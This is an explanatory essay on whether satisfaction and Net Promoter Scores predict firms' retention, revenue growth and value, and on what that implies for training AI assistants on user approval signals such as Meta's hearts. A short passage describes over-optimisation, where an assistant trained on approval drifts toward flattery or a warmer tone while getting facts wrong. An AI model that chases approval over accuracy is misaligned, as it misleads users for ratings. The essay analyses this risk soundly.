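# Whether satisfaction scores predict outcomes, and what this implies for training AI on user approval

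## What the scores measure and how a prediction is tested

A company calculates a customer satisfaction score from customers' answers to a survey question about a product, a service or the company itself. Managers use these scores to find faults and to forecast results, expecting a rise in satisfaction to be followed by a rise in revenue, profit or customer retention. Marketing researchers have argued for two decades over how well the scores predict these outcomes. Developers of AI assistants collect similar feedback through the thumbs-up or heart that users can attach to a response, and at least one large developer, Meta, has trained assistants to get more of these reactions.

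In both settings the rating is a proxy for something else, and it is often unclear what. A rating might predict the company's gain, whether the user comes back, or whether the user ends up better off, and one of these can improve without the others. A student might give high ratings to a homework assistant that supplies finished answers, and use it every day, but learn nothing. A study that found ratings and visits rising together would not detect the lack of learning.

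### The survey scores

In *The predictive ability of different customer feedback metrics for retention*, de Haan, Verhoef and Wiesel (2015) put the common survey questions to the same customers of Dutch service firms. For satisfaction, they asked how satisfied people were overall with a named company, on a scale from 1 to 7. A firm can report the average answer or the top-2-box score, which is the share of respondents who chose 6 or 7. Any changed answer moves the average, but the top-2-box score moves only when someone crosses the line between 5 and 6. The top-2-box score therefore discards information, though that information may be of little use. Earlier research had found that customers respond mainly to extreme experiences, so a step from 3 to 4 may barely change their behavior.

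The Net Promoter Score (NPS) starts from a different question: how likely are you, from 0 to 10, to recommend this company to a friend or colleague? Fred Reichheld, a business consultant, introduced it in 2003 with the claim that no other number forecasts a company's growth so well. The standard definitions appear in Bain & Company's *Introducing the Net Promoter System*, a guide from the consultancy where Reichheld is a fellow. People who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, those who answer 7 or 8 are passives, and those who answer 0 to 6 are detractors. Then:

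NPS = percentage of promoters − percentage of detractors

The result runs from −100 to 100. A company with 50% promoters, 20% passives and 30% detractors scores 20, and so does a company with 20% promoters, 80% passives and no detractors. A manager who sees only the score can't tell whether nearly a third of customers are unhappy or none are. The score also doesn't reflect changes within a band, so it rises when a customer moves from 6 to 7 but not when a customer moves from 0 to 6.

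*The Net Promoter Score (NPS) Fails to Predict Revenue Growth* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reports that Reichheld found the cut-offs by searching survey data from around 50 companies for the grouping that best explained growth. A grouping found this way may fit those companies better than it fits others.

*Stop Trying to Delight Your Customers* (Dixon, Freeman and Toman, 2010) introduced the customer effort score. Customers rate how much effort they personally had to put in to get a request handled, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), so a lower score is better. Only people who have made a request can answer, and in the Dutch sample that was about one in five.

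The effort question concerns a past episode, the satisfaction question the current relationship, and the recommendation question something the customer expects to do. Their scores can also give quite different impressions of the same people. In the 1,375 evaluations that de Haan and colleagues were able to follow up, average satisfaction was 5.14 out of 7, and 48% of answers fell in the top two boxes. The average answer to the recommendation question was 6.59 out of 10, which seems tolerable, but the NPS from those same answers was −24.

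### Score, criterion, lag and unit

The vocabulary for judging a prediction comes from psychological testing. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe the usual procedure: give the test, obtain an independent measure of the outcome (the criterion) for the same people, and compute the correlation. The study concerns predictive validity if the criterion is measured some time after the test, and concurrent validity if both are measured at about the same time. Their example is an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks but cares only about what the score predicts. A satisfaction score can be useful in the same way, for what it predicts.

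How well a score predicts loyalty depends a good deal on how loyalty is measured. Dixon and colleagues reported that effort predicted loyalty better than satisfaction or NPS did, but they measured loyalty as customers' intentions to keep buying, spend more and speak well of the company. Of the customers who reported low effort, 94% said they intended to buy again. Customers who intend to buy may not do so, and someone who has just had an easy phone call may answer every question favourably. Researchers in the Dutch study asked people two years later whether they were still customers, which is closer to measuring behaviour, though only 15% of the original evaluations had a follow-up answer.

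The criterion used to check a test is sometimes no more valid than the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who suspects that patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid, and who checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. But the psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. If dot counting and the ratings agree, they reflect some common factor, but the agreement doesn't show that the factor is rigidity. This is mostly not a problem for revenue, which a company can count, but it is a problem for a user's benefit. Someone who asks an assistant for advice about a quarrel with a sister may find the advice excellent that evening and regret it within a month, and it is not obvious which judgement a researcher should use.

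The lag needs equal care, because researchers have sometimes spoken of prediction when much of the growth came before the survey. Lundmark and colleagues write out the alternatives. A one-year forecast uses this formula:

growth = (revenue in the year after the survey ÷ revenue in the year of the survey) − 1

In one reconstruction, Reichheld's original measure averaged three annual growth rates, starting two years before the survey and ending one year after it. A company with revenue of 100, 120, 144 and 144 over those four years, surveyed in the third, would have average growth of about 13% but no growth after the survey. If its satisfaction score was high, the score would count as a successful prediction on the averaged measure, but not if only growth after the survey counted. Growth could also cause satisfaction, since a growing company has money to spend on service. Correlating the score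 with growth in the survey year doesn't show which came first either.

Researchers must also choose whether to compare firms by their scores or by changes in their scores. Suppose one retailer's NPS has stood at 60 for years while another's has climbed from 10 to 30. Researchers comparing scores would expect the first retailer to grow more, while those comparing changes would expect the second to. A firm's lasting traits, such as its sector or prices, might explain both its score and its sales. Comparing changes removes most of their influence, but changes are often small, so sampling error makes up a larger share of them. Neither method shows that raising the score would raise sales, since a good new product could lift both.

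Studies also differ in their unit, meaning who or what they compare. The Dutch researchers split every answer into parts. Suppose a customer rates a firm 5, the firm's average is 6 and the industry's average is 5.5. The customer is 1 point below the firm's average, which may help the manager decide whom to call. The firm is half a point above its industry's average, which is relevant to its position against competitors. The two gaps can predict different things, because an unhappy customer may stay with a firm whose rivals are worse. A manager who tracks one firm's score from quarter to quarter needs a third comparison, between the firm's current and past scores. Studies of AI assistants can compare responses, users or whole versions of a model, and a result for one may not hold for the others.

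### Reading the statistics

The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. With a single predictor, its square, R-squared, is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other predicts. *A misadventure of the correlation coefficient* (Rusakov, 2022) gives a rule of thumb from biology that an r above 0.7 is strong and one below 0.3 is weak. *Probability-of-Superiority SEM (PS-SEM)* translates r into a probability, which is perhaps easier to picture. At r = 0.40, someone above average on one measure has a 63% chance of being above average on the other, compared with 50% by chance.

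Under Rusakov's rule, the survey scores are weak predictors of what one customer will do. In the Dutch data, the correlation with remaining a customer two years later was 0.15 for the satisfaction answer, 0.17 for the NPS grouping and 0.18 for a top-2-box answer (a 6 or 7). A correlation of 0.18 explains about 3% of the variation. Yet the same figures imply that roughly 82% of the people who chose 6 or 7 stayed, against roughly 65% of everyone else. That gap would matter a great deal to a company with a million customers, but the company still could not tell which of them were about to leave.

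Studies of yes-or-no outcomes often report an odds ratio. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) gives the example of a coin, which has a probability of one half of landing heads and odds of 1 to 1. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports several for Meta's chatbot, where users can put a heart on a response. When the share of first-day responses with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 1.08 times as high. Suppose that 20% of users would otherwise return. Their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.08 gives odds of 0.27, which is a probability of 21.3%, so 8% higher odds here means a probability about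 1.3 percentage points higher. Researchers often misread odds ratios as ratios of probabilities. *What's the Risk* cites a review of 151 studies in obstetrics and gynaecology in which about a quarter made this mistake.

*The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar) defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. This model usually includes the assumption of no effect. Meta's researchers ran an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the results. One version of the chatbot earned about 1,000 hearts per million prompts and another about 1,097, with a p-value of 0.034. If the two versions earned hearts at the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 3 out of 100 such tests. This does not mean that the second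 version has a 97% probability of being better. The p-value also does not measure the size of the effect. The estimated effect is 97 extra hearts per million prompts, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of about 7 to 187.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation, including unstated ones. The calculation behind the 0.034 treats each prompt as independent of the others. But one person who gives out hearts freely may give several, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. A high p-value also calls for caution. A study of a dozen firms can miss even a strong relation because of noise, and Greenland and colleagues reject reading "not significant" as "no effect".

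### How approval becomes a training signal

An approval signal is any sign that a user liked a response, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a vote for one answer over another. Approval-based training optimizes a model for these signals. In the traditional method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators judge responses under written guidelines, often by picking the better of two. Han and colleagues added hearts from ordinary users, arguing that annotators may not share users' priorities. Users leave a heart on only roughly one message in a thousand.

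No developer can have people rate every response that an assistant produces during training, so the next step is to train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. From annotators' choices between pairs, it learns to give each response a score s. Under the usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the scores turn into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

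If A scores 1 point higher than B, annotators should prefer A about 73% of the time. Hearts don't come from comparing pairs of responses, so Meta's reward model estimates the chance that a single response gets a heart, based on the response, the user's latest prompt and up to ten turns of conversation. Meta trained it on a million examples, chosen so that a tenth had hearts, which is a hundred times the natural rate. Its output is therefore better read as a ranking of responses than as a literal probability.

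Then the assistant itself changes. It writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant so that responses like the high scorers become more probable. Meta's version drew four responses at a time, kept the best, and ran for something like 10,000 steps. With no restraint, this could carry the assistant into strange text on which the reward model's predictions mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift, and in its general form the procedure maximises:

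average predicted rating − β × KL(new assistant, starting assistant)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new assistant's probabilities for different responses have moved from those of the starting assistant, and β sets how large the penalty is for a given movement. Suppose the starting assistant would give a certain response 1% of the time and the new one gives it 10% of the time. Each time the new assistant gives that response, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3β. The penalty limits how far the assistant drifts but not in which direction, so it is the same for a shift towards flattery as for an equally large shift towards accuracy.

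Meta's team also kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, because the heart signal sometimes worked against proper refusals, which users seldom like. The procedure does not measure whether a user benefited. Han and colleagues acknowledge this, calling hearts practical proxies and making no claim to optimise users' true satisfaction directly.

### Monitoring, choosing and training

How much evidence a rating needs depends on how it is used. Monitoring requires the least. Bain & Company advises firms to track NPS from week to week, and quotes the chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab, who checked it first each morning. For monitoring, the score only has to rise and fall with the outcome the manager cares about while everyone keeps working as before. Even that requires a decent sample. With 400 respondents, 50% of them promoters and 30% detractors, the 95% margin of error on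 the NPS is about 9 points either way, so a five-point dip may be sampling error.

A developer can also use ratings to choose between models, either by counting hearts in an A/B test or by using the reward model to predict ratings without a user test. Han and colleagues computed each candidate's average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and proposed blocking the release of any candidate predicted to do worse. This use requires ratings to rank whole models correctly, which is harder because a candidate might gain hearts through a warmer tone while getting more facts wrong. Han and colleagues' reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and they advise using it only alongside checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety.

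Training is the most demanding use of a satisfaction score because it changes the responses being scored, whereas monitoring a model or comparing finished ones only measures responses that already exist. Over thousands of training steps, any feature that raters like can push the predicted rating up, whether or not it helps the user. A correlation between hearts and retention comes from the old assistant's responses, and the new assistant gives different ones. If training pushes the score far enough, further increases can stop improving the outcome or even harm it, even if the original correlation was sound. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

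## Whether Net Promoter Score predicts a firm's revenue growth

Reichheld argued in 2003 that companies whose customers were eager to recommend them increased their sales faster, so a firm could replace its long satisfaction surveys with one question, the basis of the NPS. Bain & Company's *One number to grow* (2005) told managers that the answers would let them predict their firm's growth relative to its competitors. About 17 years after the score was invented, Fortune reported that at least two-thirds of the 1,000 largest American companies were using it.

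Most academic researchers were not persuaded. The argument has been confusing because it concerns both whether NPS predicts growth better than any other customer measure and whether it predicts growth at all. Independent tests have given almost no support to the claim that NPS is the best predictor. Whether it predicts growth at all is harder to judge, partly because most of the tests were too small to settle it.

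### The original evidence

Reichheld wanted a better measure than satisfaction scores, which he thought had little connection with a company's performance. Bain & Company's *The measure of success* gives the example of General Motors, which in the spring of 2005 was buying full-page advertisements about its awards from J.D. Power, the best-known firm in satisfaction research. Meanwhile, its market share was sinking and its bonds were falling to junk status.

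Reichheld also distrusted retention, since customers may stay with a company out of convenience or because they have nowhere else to go. He thought a recommendation was a better sign of loyalty because people who make one risk their own reputation. Recommendations could also turn loyalty into growth, if promoters talk to their friends, some of the friends become customers, and sales rise. Each step is plausible, but the survey question covers only how likely customers are to recommend the company.

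Reichheld correlated scores gathered in 2001 and 2002 with companies' growth between 1999 and 2002. The recommendation question correlated more strongly with growth than the other questions he tried. But most of that growth happened before anyone answered the survey, so the correlation is weak evidence that the scores predict growth.

The analysis also covered few companies. Reichheld wrote of more than 400, but Lundmark and colleagues conclude that only about 50 were included, based on a paper by Satmetrix, the survey company that shares the NPS trademark. MeasuringU, a user experience research firm, counts 40 companies in seven industries in the published data, an average of fewer than six per industry.

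In groups that small, a sizable correlation can easily arise by chance. If two quantities are unrelated, the R-squared between them in a sample of n firms still averages about 1 ÷ (n − 1), which is 20% for six competitors and 33% for four. A researcher who tries several survey questions and keeps the one that correlates best with growth will get a higher figure still. That question might do no better than the others in the next set of firms.

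Reichheld later wrote in *The Microeconomics of Customer Relationships*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, that a 12-point increase in NPS corresponds on average to a doubling of a company's growth rate, with large differences between industries. The rule is awkward to test because doubling adds one percentage point for a company growing at 1% a year and ten for a company growing at 10%. A 12-point difference is also hard to detect, because when two companies each survey 400 customers, the margin of error on the difference between their scores can be about 12 points.

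*Advocacy Drives Growth* (2005), a British study by supporters of the score, addressed the concern that Bain's result depended on the years 1999 to 2002, the American market or the way the score is calculated. Its results were favourable, but they too linked the scores to growth that had already taken place.

### Whether NPS beats other questions

In 2007 Timothy Keiningham and three colleagues published the best-known challenge to the claim that NPS predicts growth, in the *Journal of Marketing*. They used about 15,500 interviews with customers of 21 Norwegian firms to compare NPS with other measures, including satisfaction and the intention to buy again, and looked for the statistical model that best explained revenue growth. That model included none of the customer measures.

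This result is weak evidence that NPS has no relation to growth, although it is often quoted as a refutation of the score. The firms were spread over five industries, and MeasuringU points out that some of these had only three firms. With three firms, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with four it has to exceed 0.95. The correlations between NPS and growth were medium to strong in two industries, security systems (four observations) and banking (32 observations), but neither was significant. Satisfaction failed the same test, although other studies have linked it to sales growth, so the Norwegian sample may have been too small.

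Keiningham's team tested the claim of superiority more directly in a second comparison, between NPS and the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), which rates large American companies using several survey questions. They used the data in Reichheld's published charts of NPS and growth. NPS had no clear advantage over the ACSI, even on data chosen to show its strength. Lundmark and colleagues caution that the critics could use only the part of the data visible in the charts, and that the full dataset, which Reichheld and Satmetrix never made public, might show a strong relation.

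*The Net Promoter Debate* (2007), a blog post defending the score, objected that the critics had departed from the original method, which compared each organisation's NPS with that organisation's growth. Satmetrix stood by its research. Other defenders welcomed the ACSI comparison because it meant that one question had done at least as well as an index built from many. That is a fair argument for NPS as a simple measure, but it does not support the claim that NPS is the best one. Ipsos' *The Net Promoter Debate*, from the research company that employed Keiningham, replied that the case for NPS had rested on its superior link to growth and that few managers would adopt a measure only because it was simple. Both sides had a commercial interest, since Ipsos sold customer research and Bain sold advice on using NPS. In Research Live's *Net Promoter Score under attack* (2007), Keiningham conceded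 that researchers needed to get better at giving executives answers that people could rally around.

Any one survey question may not predict growth much better than the others, because customers tend to answer them similarly. Quirk's, a market research magazine, published a survey in which about 1,000 Americans rated their wireless provider on four questions, one about satisfaction and three about what they were likely to do. The average correlation between the questions was 0.87. Someone who is satisfied with a phone company will usually say they would recommend it, so forecasts based on either answer will be nearly the same. Detecting a small difference between those forecasts would require data from far more companies than most industries contain.

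*Satisfaction as a predictor of future performance* (van Doorn, Leeflang and Tijs, 2013) compared NPS with several satisfaction and loyalty measures, using data from customers and firms in the Netherlands. It found NPS neither better nor worse than the other measures.

### Growth before and after the survey

The Dutch researchers also separated current growth from future growth, which Reichheld had not done. All the customer measures predicted current sales growth equally well and future sales growth equally poorly. The researchers tried lags of one, two and three years, and the one-year lag gave the best results.

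If this pattern is general, Reichheld and his critics could both have reported their data correctly. Scores would correlate with growth in the years around the survey, as he found, but would be of little use for predicting next year's sales. This would also explain some of the encouraging results in other studies. MeasuringU reviewed eight studies besides Reichheld's and found medium to strong correlations in three that used past or current revenue. Its own check on US airlines in 2013 found a strong correlation with future growth, but only after an adjustment for a major merger. In an industry with so few firms, the analyst's choice of adjustment can greatly affect the result. Morgan and Rego (2006) reported that NPS had little or no value for predicting financial results, but Keiningham, Cooil and Andreassen argue in *Net promoter, recommendations, and business performance* that Morgan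 and Rego never measured NPS.

Lundmark and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to test the original claim fairly. They complained that earlier critics had not used Reichheld's exact question with its eleven answer options. The Norwegian survey had offered ten, and the Dutch researchers had counted people who gave a score of 8 or above as promoters, instead of 9 or above. Lundmark's team ran five online surveys of American adults between 2006 and 2015 and randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the recommendation question. After removing outliers, they had 53 observations from 30 companies in eight industries. They compared the scores with six measures of revenue growth, allowing for industry and year.

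None of the six showed a statistically significant relation with NPS. The researchers rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1, so a coefficient of 0.16 means that a company at +100 would grow by 16 percentage points more than a company at −100. That was the estimate for growth from two years before the survey to one year after it, and it came closest to significance (p = 0.10). For Reichheld's own measure, an average over the same period, the coefficient was about 0.15 (p = 0.18). When the researchers counted only growth after the survey, the estimates were negative, at −0.15 over one year and −0.11 over two. These differences could all be noise, but they run in the same direction as the Dutch findings.

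Lundmark and colleagues also tested whether changing the score would make it predict growth better. They counted only people who answered 10 as promoters, then everyone who answered 7 or more, and then used the whole range of answers. They also offered five or seven answers with a verbal label on each, as survey researchers generally recommend. None of these versions predicted growth reliably. If willingness to recommend strongly drove growth, a better question should have shown a clearer relation between the two. Lundmark and colleagues consider the lack of improvement perhaps the most discouraging result for supporters of NPS. General satisfaction with a company and liking for it did not predict growth either.

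In one version of the question, customers stated the percentage chance that they would recommend a company, and higher answers went with lower growth. The researchers dismiss this absurd result, which rests on only 17 observations, as a statistical artefact, and they are surely right. But it shows how far chance can push an estimate in samples of this size, so their one hopeful finding also calls for caution. The number of times customers said they had already recommended a company was related to growth on three of the six measures, though two of these relations were only marginally significant. This analysis was exploratory, and customers always answered the question after the one about future recommendations, which may have affected their answers.

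*The Net Promoter Score (NPS) Fails to Predict Revenue Growth*, by Lundmark and colleagues, has a title that accurately describes its result, but its data don't rule out a useful relation. The estimate of −0.15, with a p-value of 0.60, implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −0.7 to +0.4. If two companies' scores differ by 20 points, which is 0.1 on the rescaled measure, the company with the higher score might be expected to grow by anything from 7 percentage points less to 4 points more in the year after the survey. Most managers would value a measure that forecast 4 extra points of growth.

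The interval conflicts with some versions of Reichheld's 12-point rule. Doubling the growth rate would mean a coefficient of about 0.33 for companies growing at 2% a year, which is inside the interval, and about 0.67 for companies growing at 4%, which is outside it. Lundmark and colleagues defend their sample on similar grounds. They had about as many observations as Reichheld seems to have had companies, so they should have been able to see a relation as strong as the one he claimed. This is a good argument against the strong claim, but it does not rule out a weak relation.

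Two features of the data would have hidden a weak relation if one existed. First, some scores were based on few people. One survey divided 145 Volkswagen customers among three versions of the question, which leaves about 48 for the original wording and a margin of error of around 25 points on the score. Second, the researchers measured growth by the total revenue of the public company that owned each brand, so they were using the opinions of a few dozen American drivers to predict the revenue of a carmaker that sells most of its cars elsewhere.

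The timing was also unlucky, because three of the five surveys took place around the recession of 2008 and 2009. Lundmark and colleagues reply that better-liked companies should still have lost less revenue than others in their industry. That is reasonable if loyal customers keep buying in a recession, but it is less convincing for car manufacturers, whose most loyal customers can put off buying a car for a year or two.

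### Changes in the score

All the tests so far compared companies' score levels, but managers conclude from NPS that they should raise their scores. A study of the American sportswear market tested both levels and changes on the same data and produced the clearest evidence that NPS can forecast sales.

The researchers followed seven large brands that together held about two-thirds of the branded market. One of the brands supplied the survey data, which a research firm had collected every month from 2013 to 2017 using Bain's recommended procedures. The survey covered 38,644 people aged 16 to 30 who had recently bought sportswear. Each person rated five brands, whether or not they were customers of those brands, for a total of 193,220 ratings. The researchers took sales figures from a separate survey of what American consumers had bought and paid. These buyers matched the people answering the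 recommendation question much better than a parent company's worldwide customers would have. The resulting dataset had 133 observations, one for each brand in each of 19 quarters.

The researchers calculated two Net Promoter Scores for every brand. One used only current customers, defined as people who had bought the brand in the past year, and averaged 43. The other used everyone who rated the brand, including people who had never bought it, and averaged −3. For each version, the researchers tested whether the score's level predicted sales growth in the next quarter, and then whether its latest change did. They controlled for the brand's prices, the number of sports it covered, its previous growth, market growth and market concentration.

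Only one of these four tests gave a significant result. When a brand's score among all potential customers rose by one point, its sales growth in the next quarter was 1.46 percentage points higher (p < 0.01). Changes in the score among current customers did not predict growth, and neither did high levels of the score in either version. High levels among all potential customers did go with a larger market share in the next quarter, as one might expect, since many people like and buy the big brands whether or not those brands are growing.

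An effect of 1.46 points is large, worth about $11 million a quarter for a brand with average sales of $3 billion a year. But adding NPS improved the model's forecast only modestly. It raised the share of variation in growth that the model explained, after a correction for the number of variables, from 32.2% to 35.0%. The extra sales also might not last. In the same models, roughly half of each extra point of growth in an unusually good quarter disappeared in the next.

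A manager would also have trouble detecting a one-point rise. Even with roughly 1,400 ratings per brand each quarter, the survey has a margin of error of about 6 points on a change from one quarter to the next. *The Net Promoter Score*, an academic review written for managers, adds that subtracting detractors from promoters makes this worse by increasing the variation in the result.

Changes in NPS predicted sales growth only in the next quarter. They did not predict growth two or three quarters later, and they had no significant relation with growth in the same quarter. Young people buy sportswear often, so a change of opinion could plausibly affect sales within months. The lag might be much longer in a business where customers buy every five years. But the result could also be partly luck, since it appeared at only one lag, and seven brands in one country are too few to rule that out. Repeating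 the test in another industry would be more useful than further analysis of this one.

NPS wasn't the single best predictor here either. A model that instead used brand consideration, a question about how willing people were to think of buying the brand, fitted equally well. Brand awareness did slightly worse, and the share of people who named the brand as their next purchase did somewhat worse still. All of these measures forecast growth when the researchers asked everyone in the market.

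### Why non-customers might matter

Asking people whether they would recommend a company they have never bought from is closer to what Reichheld originally did than most of the later tests were, because his scores came from people who were familiar with a company, including some who weren't current customers. Including non-customers also makes commercial sense, because sales can grow when existing customers buy more or when new ones arrive, and a survey of existing customers can miss much of what will bring in the new ones.

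The wider score can also rise just because a brand gains customers. Suppose a brand scores 50 among its customers and 5 among everyone else, and customers make up 20% of the people surveyed. Its overall score is 14. If customers then become 30% of the sample, the overall score rises to 18.5, although neither group's score has changed. Such a rise may well be followed by higher sales the next quarter, because the brand has just gained customers.

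The sportswear researchers checked this by splitting the score into its parts. When they entered the change in the share of customers separately, both that change and the change in opinion among non-customers predicted growth. Opinion among current customers still had no detectable effect. This suggests that the wider score reflects attitudes as well as how many people are customers, but that the information about attitudes comes from people who have not bought the brand in the past year. The non-customers' score did not predict growth when the researchers left out the share of customers.

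Current customers' scores may still be useful for forecasting. A simpler comparison in the same study, which did not account for prices or market growth, gave nearly identical results for current customers' scores and everyone's scores. Sales grew by 10.4% after quarters in which current customers' scores had risen more than average, and by 3.1% after other quarters. With everyone's scores, the figures were 10.2% and 2.8%. Both differences were only marginally significant. Only one version passed the stricter test, but this does not establish a large difference between the two.

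Lundmark and colleagues reran all their analyses with non-customers included, and the scores predicted growth no better, and sometimes less well. They compared the levels of companies' scores, and in the sportswear study levels did not predict growth either, with or without non-customers. The favourable sportswear result came from changes in the score over three months. Lundmark and colleagues could not have detected such an effect, because their surveys were mostly years apart and covered different sets of companies.

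### The present case for NPS

Bain still maintains that the score forecasts growth, though with more qualifications than in 2003. Bain & Company's *How the Net Promoter Score Relates to Growth* reports that NPS explains roughly 20% to 60% of the variation in organic growth among competitors in most industries, and that the company with the highest score grows on average more than twice as fast as its rivals. Bain & Company's *The Numbers behind the Net Promoter System* gives a wider range, 10% to 70%, and says that the growth came after the scores. Neither account includes the companies, scores or dates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the explained variation is due to chance. In an industry with six competitors, chance alone would make NPS appear to explain about 20% of the variation on average.

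Bain's defence is, in part, that critics have used the wrong kind of score. A company collects a bottom-up score from its own customers to predict how valuable each of them will be. A top-down score compares the company with its direct competitors, and only this kind is supposed to explain differences in growth. The distinction is sensible, since a score of 40 may be excellent for a cable company and poor for a hotel. But it doesn't explain away the critics' results, because Lundmark and colleagues allowed for industry in their comparisons, and the sportswear researchers studied direct competitors using Bain's own procedures.

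Bain also says the relation should be strongest in mature industries with many competitors, where customers can switch easily. This makes sense, because customers who hate a monopoly may keep paying it if they can't leave. Researchers could test this by comparing industries that differ in how easily customers can switch, but they would need to choose the industries before looking at the results. Otherwise they could too easily explain away each failure by deciding afterwards that customers had too little choice.

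Good relationships with customers are necessary for lasting profitable growth but not sufficient, since a popular bank can still lend to people who won't repay. Bain gives the example of HomeBanc, an American mortgage lender that Reichheld's book had featured for having the highest NPS among mortgage banks. It went bankrupt in the mortgage crisis of 2007.

If this version of the claim is true, companies with low scores should rarely grow for long, while companies with high scores might grow or fail. An ordinary correlation would understate this relationship. Lundmark and colleagues used a method that can detect such patterns by repeatedly dividing the companies into groups and averaging the forecasts from many different groupings. It selected the year of the survey and whether the company made cars as useful predictors of growth, but not NPS. With 53 observations, it might have missed a real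 pattern, so the result doesn't rule out the claim, but nobody has yet shown that the claim is true.

The sportswear results are the best independent support Bain has, but they also raise a further difficulty. In explaining growth, Bain describes NPS as a measure of a company's relationships with its current customers. The score that forecast sportswear sales was the one that also included people who weren't current customers.

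## Whether satisfaction predicts profit and share prices

Satisfaction scores have predicted company performance better than recommendation scores have. Researchers have linked satisfaction to cash flow, profit and stock market value, mostly using data on large American companies. But the relation is weak on average, and its size varies widely between studies. Some researchers also make the much stronger, disputed claim that investors can beat the stock market by buying shares in companies with satisfied customers.

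### From satisfaction to cash flow

Most of this research uses the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), which has measured satisfaction since 1994. Claes Fornell, a business professor at the University of Michigan, founded it. *Stock Returns on Customer Satisfaction Do Beat the Market* (Fornell, Morgeson and Hult, 2016) describes how the index works. Each year, interviewers survey roughly 70,000 American households on about 300 of the largest consumer companies, in 45 industries. A statistical model combines the answers about each company into a score from 0 to 100, updated once a year. The average is about 76. Because the same organisation surveys every company's customers, a company can't improve its score by choosing whom to ask.

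Fornell and others expect satisfaction to raise a company's value in several ways. Satisfied customers buy again, accept higher prices and need less persuading, so the company spends less on marketing. They also complain less, which lowers the cost of handling complaints and warranty claims. Their repeat purchases make income steadier, and investors pay more for income when it is steady.

Repeat purchase is the most important of these, and a standard formula gives its value:

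value of current customers = m × r ÷ (1 + i − r)

Here m is a year's profit from the customers, r is the proportion who return each year, and i is the discount rate, which makes later profit worth less than profit today. The formula adds up the profit from all future years. Next year's profit is worth r ÷ (1 + i) times this year's, the following year's is worth that fraction squared, and so on.

If 75% of customers return and the discount rate is 5%, they are worth 2.5 times a year's profit. At 80%, they are worth 3.2 times a year's profit, an increase of 28%. The same five-point rise adds more when retention is already high, since going from 90% to 95% raises the multiple from 6 to 9.5, an increase of 58%. For this reason, Fornell and colleagues expect a rise in satisfaction to matter most when satisfaction is already high.

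The calculation assumes that profit per customer stays the same. A company that raises retention from 75% to 80% by cutting prices gains nothing if the cuts reduce its margin by about 22%, and is worse off if they reduce it further.

Early tests on the index linked satisfaction to company value. Anderson, Fornell and Mazvancheryl (2004), in *Customer Satisfaction and Shareholder Value*, compared satisfaction with Tobin's q, a company's stock market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. A 1% rise in satisfaction was associated with a rise of about 1% in shareholder value, but the relation varied considerably between industries. *Customer satisfaction, earnings and firm value* also used Tobin's q and found that satisfaction was related to a company's value even after allowing for its earnings.

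*Customer Satisfaction and Stock Prices* (Fornell, Mithas and colleagues, 2006) reported a much larger figure. In 601 yearly observations from 1994 to 2002, a company with a 1% higher satisfaction score had a market value about 4.6% higher. This estimate adjusts only for the company's recorded assets and debts and for the year, so it may include differences between industries that have nothing to do with satisfaction. Anderson's team did more to remove lasting differences between companies, which may partly explain its smaller figure.

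Cash flow is a more direct test than market value because it doesn't depend on investors' opinions. *Customer Satisfaction, Cash Flow, and Shareholder Value* (Gruca and Rego, 2005) found that satisfaction raised the future growth of cash flow and reduced its variability. One extra point on the 100-point index was associated with 7% more cash flow, an estimated $55 million for the average company in the sample. The result on variability is perhaps more informative, because a good year would probably raise both satisfaction and cash flow without making cash flow steadier.

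### Six measures on the same companies

A company choosing what to track needs to know which customer measure forecasts best. Morgan and Rego (2006), in *The Value of Different Customer Satisfaction and Loyalty Metrics*, compared six of them using ACSI data from 1994 to 2000. The American Marketing Association's *which customer metric best predicts financial performance* gives the sample as 80 companies. The six measures were:

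- average satisfaction
- top-2-box satisfaction
- how likely customers were to buy again
- the proportion who complained
- the average number of recommendations they made
- "net promoters"

Morgan and Rego tested each customer feedback measure against six measures of business performance, including sales growth, market share and total return to shareholders. Average satisfaction predicted performance best, and the top-2-box score also predicted it well. Likelihood of buying again and complaints predicted some outcomes but not others. The two measures based on recommendation had little or no predictive value.

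*morgan rego study results* (2006), a blog post, reports that net promoters had no significant relation with any of the six outcomes. The number of recommendations had a significant relation with two, including a negative one with gross margins. The post also says net promoters explained 12% of the variation in sales growth. That is hard to reconcile with a non-significant result in a sample of this size, unless other variables in the model explained most of it. According to *Discussion & Implications* (2006), from the same blog, the study's advice was to drop recommendations and track the other four measures together.

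The case against recommendation measures is weaker than it looks, because this study did not calculate net promoters from the NPS question. Keiningham and colleagues also object to its count of recommendations, mainly because neither measure adjusted properly for neutral word of mouth, such as mentioning a change of phone company to a colleague. Their objection carries some weight because they were leading critics of NPS and had no reason to defend it. They accepted that the study was valuable for its other measures, and knew of no other study that had tracked such measures over time so comprehensively.

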